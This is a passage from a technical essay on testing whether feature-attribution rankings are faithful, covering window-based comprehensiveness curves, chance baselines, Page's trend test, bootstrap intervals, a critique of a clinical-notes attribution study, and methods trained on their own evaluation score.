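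The follow-up, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (Chen and Nordling, 2026), trained a separate network for each of eight recording conditions. Beyond Intuition had a median score of 0.837 for people sitting still in moderate light, but −0.178 in dim light (40 lux). Chen and Nordling also correlated two measures of the explanations, one of them SaCo, with three measures of performance within individual participants. Of the 252 correlations, 28 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the 13 they expected by chance. The excess suggests that some links are real, but 186 of the correlations were smaller than 0.10, so any links are mostly weak.

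### Random rankings as the comparison

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would get. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes significance tests against random or naive explanations as a common strategy and lists 15 papers that use them. For example, *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masks inputs cumulatively in attribution order and in random order, then tests whether the average gap between the two curves differs from zero. Over 30 sales series, the attribution order was clearly better than random, although individual series could differ substantially from the average.

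For rank correlations in the window test, chance can be worked out without running the model. In a random ranking, every window is a random set of features of the same size, so no position is special and all K! orders of the effects are equally likely. This is true for any model, even when features interact, provided that the windows are equal in size and the evaluator breaks ties at random. Spearman's correlation then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

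$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}$$

which is 0.33 for ten windows and 0.14 for fifty.

The standard deviation of a random ranking's score matters as much as its average. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the rank correlation between SHAP scores and the model's sensitivity to each feature averaged 0.626 for California house prices and 0.290 for wine quality. The paper describes both as far above the random value of zero. That may well be right for averages over many inputs and models. But the wine data have 11 features, and ranking them at random for a single wine would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a score of 0.29 for one wine would be unremarkable.

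Comparing the heights of the curve with chance does require extra model calls. Each window of a random ranking is a random set of features, so the evaluator can draw 200 random sets of five words, remove each set in turn, and plot the middle 95% of the average effects as a band behind the comprehensiveness curve. The top windows of a useful ranking should be above the band. The band takes 200 calls per note, compared with 50 for the curve when there are 250 features. However, the same band works for every attribution method tested with that replacement value.

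A random ranking is easy to beat. A naive ranking made without using the model, such as words sorted by how often they occur, can be harder to beat, especially when zeros replace the removed words.

### Testing for a trend

The evaluator measures every window on the same notes and so needs a test for repeated measurements. The Friedman test, which *DocXEval* used to compare attribution methods, can detect that some windows differ but not that they differ in the expected order. A test that uses the expected order has more power, meaning it is more likely to detect a real trend. *Linear Mixed Effects Models under Inequality Constraints with Applications* gives an example with 48 subjects in four groups of 12, where the standard test for any difference had a power of 0.58, substantially lower than that of a test designed for trends.

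Page's test, published by Ellis Page in 1963, is designed for a predicted order and repeated measurements. For a comprehensiveness curve, it works like this:

1. In each note, rank the K effects from 1 for the largest to K for the smallest.
2. Add up the ranks for each window over all N notes to get R<sub>k</sub>.
3. Multiply each total by its window's position and add the results:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,R_k$$

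For a rising curve, the smallest effect gets rank 1 instead. L is largest when every note follows the expected order. With more than about 20 notes, the evaluator can convert it to a standard score, which turns out to depend only on the average of the notes' Spearman correlations:

$$z = \bar\rho\,\sqrt{N(K-1)}$$

With ten windows and 100 notes, an average correlation of 0.1 gives z = 3, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about once in 740 times. With 10,000 notes, an average correlation of only 0.01 gives the same z. Because even a very weak trend is likely to be significant on a large test set, the evaluator should report the average correlation as well as the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance.

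A significant trend also doesn't mean that every part of the curve is in order. *Using the Bernoulli trial approaches for detecting ordered alternatives* (Chang, Chin and colleagues, 2013) warns that tests of this kind frequently detect an ordered trend where none exists. Suppose window 1 has the largest effect in every note and the other nine are in random order. The average correlation is 0.27, and with 100 notes z is 8.2, although nine-tenths of the ranking is meaningless. Repeating the test without the first window would show this.

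Page's test is valid against random rankings only if each note has its own ranking, because it requires that the order of effects in one note be unrelated to the order in another when the rankings are random. If all notes share a ranking, a random shuffle might put "sepsis" in window 2, which would then have a large effect in many notes at once. The notes would agree because they share the same windows, and the test would wrongly count that agreement as strong evidence about the order.

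When all notes share a ranking, a permutation test can account for this by shuffling the positions of whole windows, using the same shuffle for every note, and recomputing the average correlation thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose average correlation is at least as high as that of the real order. This requires no new model calls because the effect of each window is already known. With K windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/K!, so three windows can never give a p-value below 1/6, however many notes there are.

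### Intervals and individual curves

An evaluator who wants to know whether a rise in the curve is real needs an interval for the difference between the two windows. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The evaluator draws notes at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the difference, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. If some patients have several notes, the evaluator should draw patients instead. Chen and Nordling's 141 clips come from only 12 people, so they carry less information than clips of 141 different people would.

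The difference between two windows' effects should be computed within each note before averaging, because a note that reacts strongly to one removal often reacts strongly to another. Suppose the effects of two windows each have a standard deviation of 0.10 across 100 notes and a correlation of 0.8. Treating the effects as unrelated gives an interval of ±0.028 for the difference, while pairing them by note gives ±0.012.

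Fifty windows have 49 neighbouring pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average if no neighbours differed. Kavak and Wachinger deal with a similar problem using paired tests and Holm's correction. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

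An average curve can also fall steadily when many individual curves don't. If half the notes have effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other half have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25 to 0.20, even though the effects rise in half the notes. An evaluator can show this variation by plotting a sample of individual curves behind the average, or by reporting the share of notes with a positive rank correlation.

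### Which windows should differ

We shouldn't expect every pair of neighbouring windows to differ, because the attribution method can't always rank their features reliably. Gradient SHAP and other methods based on random sampling give slightly different scores each time they run, so features with similar scores can swap places in the ranking.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests how many of the top ranks are reliable. The procedure tests whether the first feature's true score is higher than all the others, then whether the second feature's is higher than all those below it, and stops at the first failure. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it usually verified only one or two ranks of a Shapley ranking, and never more than six. For more than a quarter of the applicants, it could not verify even the top feature at the 5% error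 level. These failures reflect errors in estimating the scores, so more sampling would allow more ranks to be verified.

They also give a formula for the number of random draws needed to separate two features. If the estimated scores are φ<sub>i</sub> and φ<sub>j</sub>, and single draws have standard deviations σ<sub>i</sub> and σ<sub>j</sub>, each feature needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

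draws, where z is 1.96 at the 5% level. In the discharge note from the beginning, "sepsis" scored 0.45 and "antibiotics" 0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.2 per draw, separating them takes 8 draws. Separating "hypothyroidism" at 0.12 from "tablet" at 0.10 takes 769, because the gap is a tenth as large.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, studied the whole ranking. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four datasets and measured how separate the score distributions of neighbouring features were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Features near the bottom were generally harder to separate than those near the top. When they packed more features into the same range of true importance, fewer of the top ranks were reliable. A list of 250 words is therefore likely to have a long tail in which the order is mostly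 arbitrary.

However, perfect separation doesn't make a ranking correct. SHAP scored 1 throughout on two of the datasets because its importance scores barely changed between runs. Integrated gradients normally uses no random sampling, so it would also separate any two features with different scores, even if it ranked them in the wrong order.

Before the test, the evaluator can also check which windows the attribution method reliably separates. The evaluator runs the method 50 times, fixes the windows using the average scores, and adds up each run's scores within each window. If window 4 has a higher total than window 5 in at least 95% of the runs, the method clearly ranks window 4 above window 5. If not, a rise in the curve between them is not evidence against the ranking. The evaluator can treat windows at the bottom that can't be separated as one group and limit the trend test to the windows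 above them.

The expected difference must also be large enough for the test to detect. In an additive model with matching replacement values, the difference between two windows' effects should equal the difference between their total attributions. If the totals are 0.20 and 0.08, the expected difference of 0.12 is ten times the ±0.012 interval calculated above, so a reversal would be surprising. If they are 0.080 and 0.075, the expected difference of 0.005 is smaller than the interval, and the evaluator would need about 615 notes to have an even chance of detecting it.

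### Window size

Wider windows make differences easier to detect. If contributions fall by a constant δ from one rank to the next, each feature in a window of size w is w ranks above its counterpart in the next window, so the two totals differ by

$$w \cdot w\delta = w^2\delta$$

Doubling the window size w quadruples the difference between windows. In the six-feature example, the difference is 1 with one feature per window, 4 with two and 9 with three. If each feature adds independent noise of the same size, the noise in a window grows only with the square root of w. However, wider windows hide more swaps.

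Wu and colleagues varied the number of windows per image to measure how much this setting matters. They averaged the scores over three transformers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Attribution method | 5 windows | 10 windows | 20 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-MM | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
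| ATTCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |

Transformer-MM's score fell by 40% when the number of windows rose from 5 to 20, while the scores of ATTCAT and integrated gradients rose slightly. The order of the methods also changed. ATTCAT was far behind Partial LRP with 5 windows and almost level with Transformer-MM with 20. Wu and colleagues suggest that some methods are less faithful under a finer test. Another likely cause is that differences between narrow windows are smaller, so interactions and artefacts of the replacement can reverse them more easily. In either case, a SaCo score can't be interpreted without knowing the number of windows.

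An evaluator should therefore choose several window sizes before seeing any curves and report the results for all of them. For 250 features, sizes of 5, 10 and 25 divide the list evenly into 50, 25 and 10 windows. Computing all three comprehensiveness curves takes 86 model calls per note, including one for the original input. All three sizes have a boundary after rank 50, so if the curve rises there at every size, the problem is unlikely to come from just a few features next to the boundary.

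## What the curves showed on clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues ran the window test on hospital discharge notes using only one window size, five features. They concluded that attribution methods can find informative words but don't reliably put them in the right order. That may be true, but correct rankings could also have produced much of what they saw.

### The notes and the network

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. Zhou and colleagues used the ten most frequent diagnosis codes. Diabetes, hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood) and hypothyroidism make up two-thirds of the records, and anemia only 3%.

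The two datasets with 250 features use TF-IDF, which gives a word a high value if it is frequent in one note but rare in the others. One contains only single words, and the other also includes word pairs. The topics in the third dataset are groups of words that tend to occur together.

The attribution methods were applied to MultiResCNN, a convolutional network for assigning diagnosis codes, which did best on most accuracy measures. It chose the right code for about 74% of notes with either word list, but only 37% with topics. The dataset used for the faithfulness results isn't specified in the text, but it was probably one of the word lists, because the top features for septicemia are words such as "sepsis".

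The codes' shares add up to 100%, so each note seems to be assigned only one code, even though many patients must have several of these conditions. The network therefore probably divides a total probability of 1 among the ten codes. If so, the earlier guarantees of a steady trend don't apply.

### Scores by method and by diagnosis

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods overall using two cumulative scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They chose them because Chan and colleagues had found that these two metrics give real explanations better scores than random ones more often than four other metrics do. That finding doesn't extend to window curves or to added noise.

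| Attribution method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Sensitivity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature permutation | 0.510 | 0.267 | 0.591 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.506 | 0.271 | 0.584 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.484 | 0.298 | 0.563 |

They describe the first two methods as "critically better" than integrated gradients. This is too strong for comprehensiveness, where one diagnosis, infection with *Clostridium difficile*, accounts for much of the difference. Without it, Gradient SHAP averages 0.471 and integrated gradients 0.462. But on each of the other two scores, integrated gradients did worse than Gradient SHAP for nine of the ten diagnoses, so it does seem slightly worse on this network. Feature permutation and Gradient SHAP are practically tied.

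The scores vary much more between diagnoses than between methods. These are the results for feature permutation:

| Diagnosis | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.999 | 0.102 | 0.475 |
| *C. difficile* infection | 0.783 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| Diabetes | 0.591 | 0.212 | 0.842 |
| Hypercholesterolemia | 0.503 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Septicemia | 0.468 | 0.518 | 0.287 |
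| Chronic hepatitis C | 0.467 | 0.344 | 0.528 |
| Unspecified hepatitis C | 0.409 | 0.310 | 0.514 |
| Hyperlipidemia | 0.404 | 0.192 | 0.928 |
| Anemia | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.559 |
| Hypertension | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.761 |

A low comprehensiveness score doesn't necessarily mean a poor ranking. The probability can't drop by more than its original value, so if the network gave hypertension an average probability of 0.40, even a perfect ranking couldn't score above 0.40. Zhou and colleagues don't report the original probabilities.

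The sensitivity scores suggest that the noise was large. For hyperlipidemia, adding noise to the top features lowered the probability by 0.928 on average, while removing the same features lowered it by 0.404. An effect more than twice that of removal doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' description of sensitivity as a test of "subtle perturbations". Most TF-IDF values are well below 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would usually be much larger than the values themselves.

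Large noise could also explain why the two scores rank the diagnoses so differently. If the noise makes a note unrecognisable, the network may return similar probabilities whatever the note contained. If those probabilities are higher for *C. difficile* infection and septicemia than for the other diagnoses, noise would lower these two the least, which matches the table. The sensitivity scores would then partly measure which codes the network rates as most likely when its input is meaningless.

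### What the curves looked like

Zhou and colleagues plotted window curves for each diagnosis to test the order of the features. For feature permutation and Gradient SHAP, sufficiency rose as expected until somewhere between the second and fourth windows, then stayed level or gradually fell. They took this as a sign that some features were out of order. The curves for integrated gradients were similar but fluctuated more.

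Sensitivity was expected to fall from one window to the next, but the curves had several spikes. In the hyperlipidemia curve for feature permutation, sensitivity was higher in the fifth and sixth windows, which hold ranks 21 to 30, than in the third and fourth. Gradient SHAP also had a large spike at the fifth window. Integrated gradients had more and larger spikes.

The paper gives the expected direction of the comprehensiveness curves but doesn't describe any of them. This is a serious gap because these curves are much less prone to distortion from unnatural inputs than the sufficiency curves.

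### Why sufficiency could level off or fall

A sufficiency curve levels off early if the network relies on only a few words, as the hypothyroidism results suggest it sometimes did. A comprehensiveness score of 0.999 is possible only if removing the top 1% of features, two or three words out of 250, already cut the probability from almost 1 to almost 0. Those words are all in the first window, so keeping any later window on its own would probably give a probability close to zero. The correct curve would therefore jump at the second window and then stay flat.

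A curve that rises and then falls needs a different explanation, possibly that some high-ranked words count against the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues found that low values of "antibiotics", "diarrhea" and "infection" go with a group of diagnoses that includes hyperlipidemia and diabetes. A network could easily learn to treat high values of these words as evidence against hyperlipidemia, and a ranking by absolute size would then put them near the top.

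Suppose a blank note has log-odds of −2 for hyperlipidemia, and four windows, correctly ordered by absolute size, add 5, −1.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The full note then has log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88.

| Window kept | Log-odds | Probability | Distance from 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 2 | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −1.7 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

The curve peaks at the second window because that window pushes the probability below that of a blank note. The later windows hardly change the probability of a blank note, so the curve drops and levels off. Zhou and colleagues describe this shape, which occurs here with a ranking that contains no mistake.

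Redundant words could also make the curve fall. If "diabetes" and "insulin" carry similar information, feature permutation gives both a low rank, but keeping either word alone may restore much of the original probability. A window far down the list then restores more of the probability than the windows above it.

### What could cause the spikes

The spikes for hyperlipidemia can't be dismissed as disorder among unimportant words, since ranks 21 to 30 are within the top 12% of the list. Too few noise draws are also unlikely to explain them. The test set should contain about 2,400 hyperlipidemia notes, and with one draw per note, the earlier formula for a linear model gives an error of about 1.6% of the curve's height.

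But the spikes could reflect weights, which the noise test measures and the three ranking methods don't. Even feature permutation, the closest of the three to the noise test, depends on both a feature's weight and how much the feature varies between notes. For example, a word with a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves a linear model's output by 0.10. A rarer word with a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.01 moves it by 0.05. Feature permutation correctly ranks the first word higher, but noise of equal size changes the output 2.5 times as much when added to the second.

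The choice of codes may add to the problem. Hyperlipidemia (code 272.4) and pure hypercholesterolemia (272.0) are closely related. A word that separates the two may be absent from most hyperlipidemia notes and contribute little to their predictions. Adding noise to it could still move probability from one code to the other and produce a spike.

Comparing the effects of removal and noise would help explain the spike. If removing the fifth and sixth windows also had an unusually large effect, a misplaced word would be the most likely explanation. If only noise had a large effect, the spike would probably reflect weights. Gradient SHAP's spike at the same window doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two methods chose similar words and one word could have caused both spikes.

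### Redundant words in earlier work on clinical notes

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) measured how much redundancy can hide a feature's importance. Two of its eight datasets come from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database, one for detecting diabetes and the other for distinguishing chronic from acute anemia. The notes average more than 2,200 words, so they repeat a lot of information.

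The test applies ROAR, the remove-and-retrain method, to text and compares each ranking with random masking. The standard version keeps the ranking fixed as more words are masked. The recursive version recomputes it after each step, so words with the same information as the masked ones can move up. On the diabetes notes, ranking words by gradient beat random masking only in the recursive version, because with a fixed ranking, the remaining words with the same information hid the effect.

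The comprehensiveness curve has the same weakness, so even if Zhou and colleagues had described a flat or irregular one, it wouldn't have shown that the ranking was wrong.

Some of Madsen and colleagues' results support the conclusion about order. They found that performance usually dropped most with the first 10% or 20% of words, and inferred that rankings become noisy further down. One of their clearest examples was a recurrent network on the diabetes notes. Integrated gradients also did poorly there, scoring 11% compared with 57% for the plain gradient. The score is the area between a method's curve and the random one, as a percentage of the largest possible area.

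### Missing comparisons

Zhou and colleagues don't report error bars, or results for a random ranking or any other window size. Neither reviewer of their paper asked for these.

Without a random ranking for comparison, we can't tell whether a comprehensiveness score of 0.51 is good. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) count a ranking as faithful only if masking its top words hurts performance more than masking random ones. By that standard, the clinical scores don't establish that any of the three methods is faithful. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* includes random comparisons on records from the same hospital database and tests three ways of replacing removed events.

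The number of spikes is just as hard to judge. If the windows were in random order, the middle one of any three neighbours would be the highest a third of the time, so a curve with 50 windows would have 16 peaks on average. A curve with only "several" spikes could be much smoother than a random one. With ten diagnoses and three methods, there are also thirty sensitivity curves in which to notice a striking example.

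Error bars would show which bumps are larger than the sampling error, and repeating the study with several trained networks would show which depend on a particular training run. Results can vary a lot between runs. The 11% score for integrated gradients on the diabetes notes, for example, is an average over five runs, with a 95% interval from about −4% to 20%.

Other window sizes would help locate the cause of a spike. For example, perturbing the words at ranks 21 to 30 one at a time would show whether one word caused the hyperlipidemia spikes or several contributed. This would take ten more altered inputs per note.

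Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also suggest a remedy for the unnatural inputs that can distort sufficiency curves. In half of the training examples, they mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, so that the model learns to handle incomplete inputs. Similar training might make the clinical sufficiency curves easier to trust, although they would then describe a different network.

### Integrated gradients on other hospital data

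Integrated gradients' low ranking doesn't carry over to other clinical models. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, using diagnosis codes and laboratory results instead of notes. They trained three networks to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

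Integrated gradients beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task, and beat Kernel SHAP in seven. Only an attention-based method did better, winning four of the six possible comparisons. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values without gradients, so these results don't directly contradict the result for Gradient SHAP, but they make a general verdict against integrated gradients hard to defend. Two other well-known methods, LIME and DeepLIFT, each lost to the random ranking in three of the nine combinations, so we can't assume that a method will beat chance on clinical data.

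Fan and colleagues also list the study by Zhou and colleagues as having no public code. Anyone rerunning the curves with a random ranking would therefore have to rebuild the experiment and guess the replacement values and the amount of noise.

### The case for a built-in explanation

Zhou and colleagues use the irregular curves to argue for their own system, Pattern Discovery and Disentanglement (PDD), which they describe as interpretable by design. *Interpretable Disease Prediction from Clinical Text by Leveraging Pattern Disentanglement*, by an overlapping team (Ehghaghi, Zhou and colleagues), had already applied PDD to clinical notes and listed a comparison with popular interpretability methods as future work. The window test was therefore part of a study meant to show PDD's advantages. This doesn't invalidate the results, but it is a reason to want the missing comparisons.

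PDD divides each feature's values into ranges and looks for ranges that occur together more often than by chance. It separates these associations into groups and assigns each note to the diagnosis whose patterns it matches best. A user can see the patterns and trace them back to individual notes. For example, SHAP links the word "tablet" with septicemia, while PDD also shows that low values of "tablet" go with the diagnosis.

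This is useful information that a ranking leaves out. PDD also classified well, with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the ten diagnoses) of 0.841 on the list with word pairs, compared with 0.589 for MultiResCNN. But its patterns describe associations in the notes and can't explain why MultiResCNN made a prediction. A hospital that uses MultiResCNN would still need an attribution method or have to replace the network with PDD.

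Zhou and colleagues also didn't test PDD the way they tested the other methods. They say a direct feature-level comparison is difficult because PDD produces ranges of values, not single scores. But a simple version seems possible. An evaluator could remove the words in a note's strongest matching patterns, then those in its weaker ones, and check whether PDD changes its diagnosis more often in the first case.

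## Whether passing the test shows that the ranking is right

If a ranking gives steady curves at several window sizes and with two replacement values, it agrees with the effects of the removals in the test. Testing whether the ranking is right in any further sense requires other evidence, such as results from a model whose important features are known in advance, or from directly changing the network's internal workings.

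### Planted answers

Some benchmarks construct the data so that the right answer is known in advance. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so the same dog should matter much more to the first network's predictions. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

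They then scored attribution methods in three ways: whether the object received more attribution from the object network than from the scene network, whether the scene network's attribution to a region dropped when a dog covered it, and whether a dog-like patch designed to leave the output unchanged also left the attribution unchanged. Grad-CAM did well on all three. The plain gradient did well on the last two but gave the object similar attribution in both networks, so the order of the methods depended on which score was used, even though the correct answer was known.

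*ChaosMining* (2024) mixes relevant features with noise. In its simplest datasets, a formula computes the target from a few inputs, and the network also receives 100 irrelevant ones. A method's score is the share of relevant features among those it ranks highest. The plain gradient usually scored higher than integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation. Ablation scored higher than the gradient in one image condition, where small pictures were placed at the centre of flower photographs.

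Neither benchmark computed perturbation scores, so neither shows whether the methods that found the planted features would also have scored best on perturbation. Results for feature ablation, the method most like a removal test, hint that they might not. It did unusually well on monotonicity correlation in *DocXEval* but usually scored lower than the gradient in *ChaosMining*. But the two studies used different data and networks, and the *ChaosMining* score ignores the order of the top features.

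A planted answer also describes the data, but the network may have learned something else. In *ChaosMining*, all the attribution methods found more of the planted features when the network predicted better. A network that predicts poorly may depend on the noise, in which case a faithful ranking has to include the noise and scores lower as a result. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) mentions this criticism of tests against a fixed answer.

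Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring importance on the trained network itself. They generate images, tables and time series from separate components, such as the wings of a bird, which they can remove without leaving artefacts. The true importance of component j is

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

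where S<sub>j</sub> is the set of features that make up the component. They tested nine attribution methods against this standard and report significant limitations. But the formula is also the height of a comprehensiveness curve with one component per window. A ranking that matches g passes that version of the window test by definition, so the benchmark can't provide independent evidence that the test picks the right rankings. It does give the test a setting in which the altered inputs aren't strange to the network.

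*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a perturbation score called soft faithfulness with human judgements of which pieces of the reasoning that language models write out before they answer were faithful. Given one faithful and one unfaithful piece picked at random, the score rated the faithful one higher only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. The suggested reason is that a model that really solved the problem can work out the answer again when some steps are missing. The 35% figure doesn't apply to rankings of input features, but redundant words in a clinical note flatten a comprehensiveness curve in the same way.

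### Criteria that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that faithfulness scores can conflict by using a model with four features. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. When only two features are present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 5 for 1 and 4, and 6 for 3 and 4. With one feature or none, it is 0.

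They compare three explanations using three scores. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the attributions and the measured effects, here of removing single features. The other two scores are sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top two features. Each score prefers a different explanation. We can also run the window test on this model and compare the comprehensiveness curves:

| Ranking | Score that prefers it | Windows of one | Windows of two |
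|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity | 12, 3, 2, 1 (passes) | 14, 19 (fails) |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | Sufficiency | 3, 2, 12, 1 (fails) | 15, 13 (passes) |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | Comprehensiveness | 2, 1, 12, 3 (fails) | 19, 14 (passes) |

The first ranking matches the single-feature effects exactly, but it fails when each window holds two features. The other two rankings fail with windows of one feature and pass with windows of two. So a ranking can pass at one window size and fail at another, even when the model is this small and adding a feature never lowers its output.

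Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published scores in a common form and sort them into three groups. Scores in the first group check whether the attributions predict or track changes in the output. The second group consists of comprehensiveness, AOPC and PGI, which are all higher when the top features have larger effects. Scores in the third group check whether the top features are enough to preserve the output, or whether the remaining features can change without affecting it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that each score tests a different claim that someone might read into an attribution, rather than imperfectly measuring a single quantity, because an attribution doesn't come with a fixed claim about the model.

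The window test also fits this form, because one can correlate the effect of removing each window with that window's position. That puts the test in the first group, although it checks a weaker claim because it uses only the order of the attributions. A ranking can therefore pass the window test and get a poor comprehensiveness score without contradiction, which may partly explain why SaCo correlates only weakly with cumulative scores.

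Which claim matters depends on how the ranking is used. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for choosing the "principal reasons" that a lender must give after refusing credit. The procedure computes Shapley values relative to a reference applicant who would be approved, and reports the factors with the largest values. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each of the first two factors, so a lender giving two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries.

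With one factor per window, the comprehensiveness curve for this ranking is 3, 2.5, 4, 4, so the ranking fails the test. An applicant looking for errors would want to know this, because if the lender had recorded their credit use wrongly, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the penalty of 4 instead applied when *either* factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, and the window test would give both factors an effect of zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in the first case but don't supply a rule to replace it.

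They find clearer grounds for choosing the reference applicant, whose values serve as the replacements. The lender has to explain in the notice why it refused an application it might have approved, so they favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers' own illustration used a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

### Training attributions on the score

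A high score is harder to interpret when the attribution method was trained to get it. This is the case for Ra-NEM, the small network trained in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. It reads the internal representations of the image model it explains, whose weights stay fixed. Each training step works like this:

1. Ra-NEM gives every pixel of a training image an attribution, and random noise shuffles the ranking a little.
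2. The top k pixels stay in the image, for a randomly chosen k, and zeros, blur or noise replace the others.
3. The image model classifies the result.
4. Ra-NEM's weights change so as to raise the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact image.

Ra-NEM maximizes a quantity whose average over random values of k is the area under the insertion curve. The evaluation used 1,000 other photographs. Its score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The table gives the results for Ra-NEM and four of the eight other methods.

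| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| Plain gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |

Ra-NEM was the best method on three of the four models but only fifth of nine on VGG16, so training a method on a score evidently doesn't guarantee that it will score best. The paper's explanation is that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong area because it predicts each ranking in one go, without testing it on the image.

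Ra-NEM also did well on other measures. On ResNet50, replacing the 16.8% of the input that it ranked highest with zeros was enough to change the prediction, compared with 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for integrated gradients. This is hardly an independent check, because the deletion curve also replaces features with zeros, starting from the top of the ranking. A better check was to replace the image model's weights with random values. The correlation between Ra-NEM's attributions before and after this change averaged 0.05, so they depend on what the model has learned. This rules out the possibility that Ra-NEM just outlines the object in the picture, but it doesn't show that the order of the pixels is right.

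There is a reasonable case for training on the score. If an explanation is supposed to show which k pixels best preserve the prediction, searching for those pixels is the obvious way to produce one, even when the best sets aren't nested and no single ranking can be ideal for every k. But training on the score makes methods harder to compare. Ra-NEM was trained with the same replacement values that the evaluation used, while integrated gradients was not fitted to them, so Ra-NEM's lead is partly a result of that training.

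Repeating the evaluation with other replacement values doesn't remove that advantage. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM came first with noise, zeros and blur, but its training had included all three. The paper calls the ranking of methods stable across these replacements. However, RISE beat integrated gradients with each of the three but lost to it, 0.253 to 0.332, in the main results, which combine blur for insertion with zeros for deletion. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that rankings based on these curves are highly sensitive to the replacement value.

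Other methods also train on faithfulness scores. Guo and colleagues use their ten metrics to train an explainer. Kavak and Wachinger point out that DiffIG, a variant of integrated gradients, steers its paths with a predictor of the score it is tested on. That training seems to have mattered little, since DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with the steering switched off. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging over many paths.

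A window curve would be a fairer test of Ra-NEM than the insertion curve, because Ra-NEM's training never removes a block of features from the middle of the ranking while keeping everything ranked above it. The window curve would lose this advantage if someone trained a method on window curves.

### The right output by another route

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that a ranking optimized for the insertion curve alone can be misleading. Its method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), adjusts a series of masks separately for each image to keep the model's output for the original class as high as possible. The masks hide 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the picture, and each visible region lies inside the next larger one. EQO then averages the masks to rank the pixels.

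To see whether these pixels work through the same internal features as the intact image, they look at the channels in the network's last block of features before classification. Each channel is a detector that responds to some visual pattern. For each image, the test goes like this:

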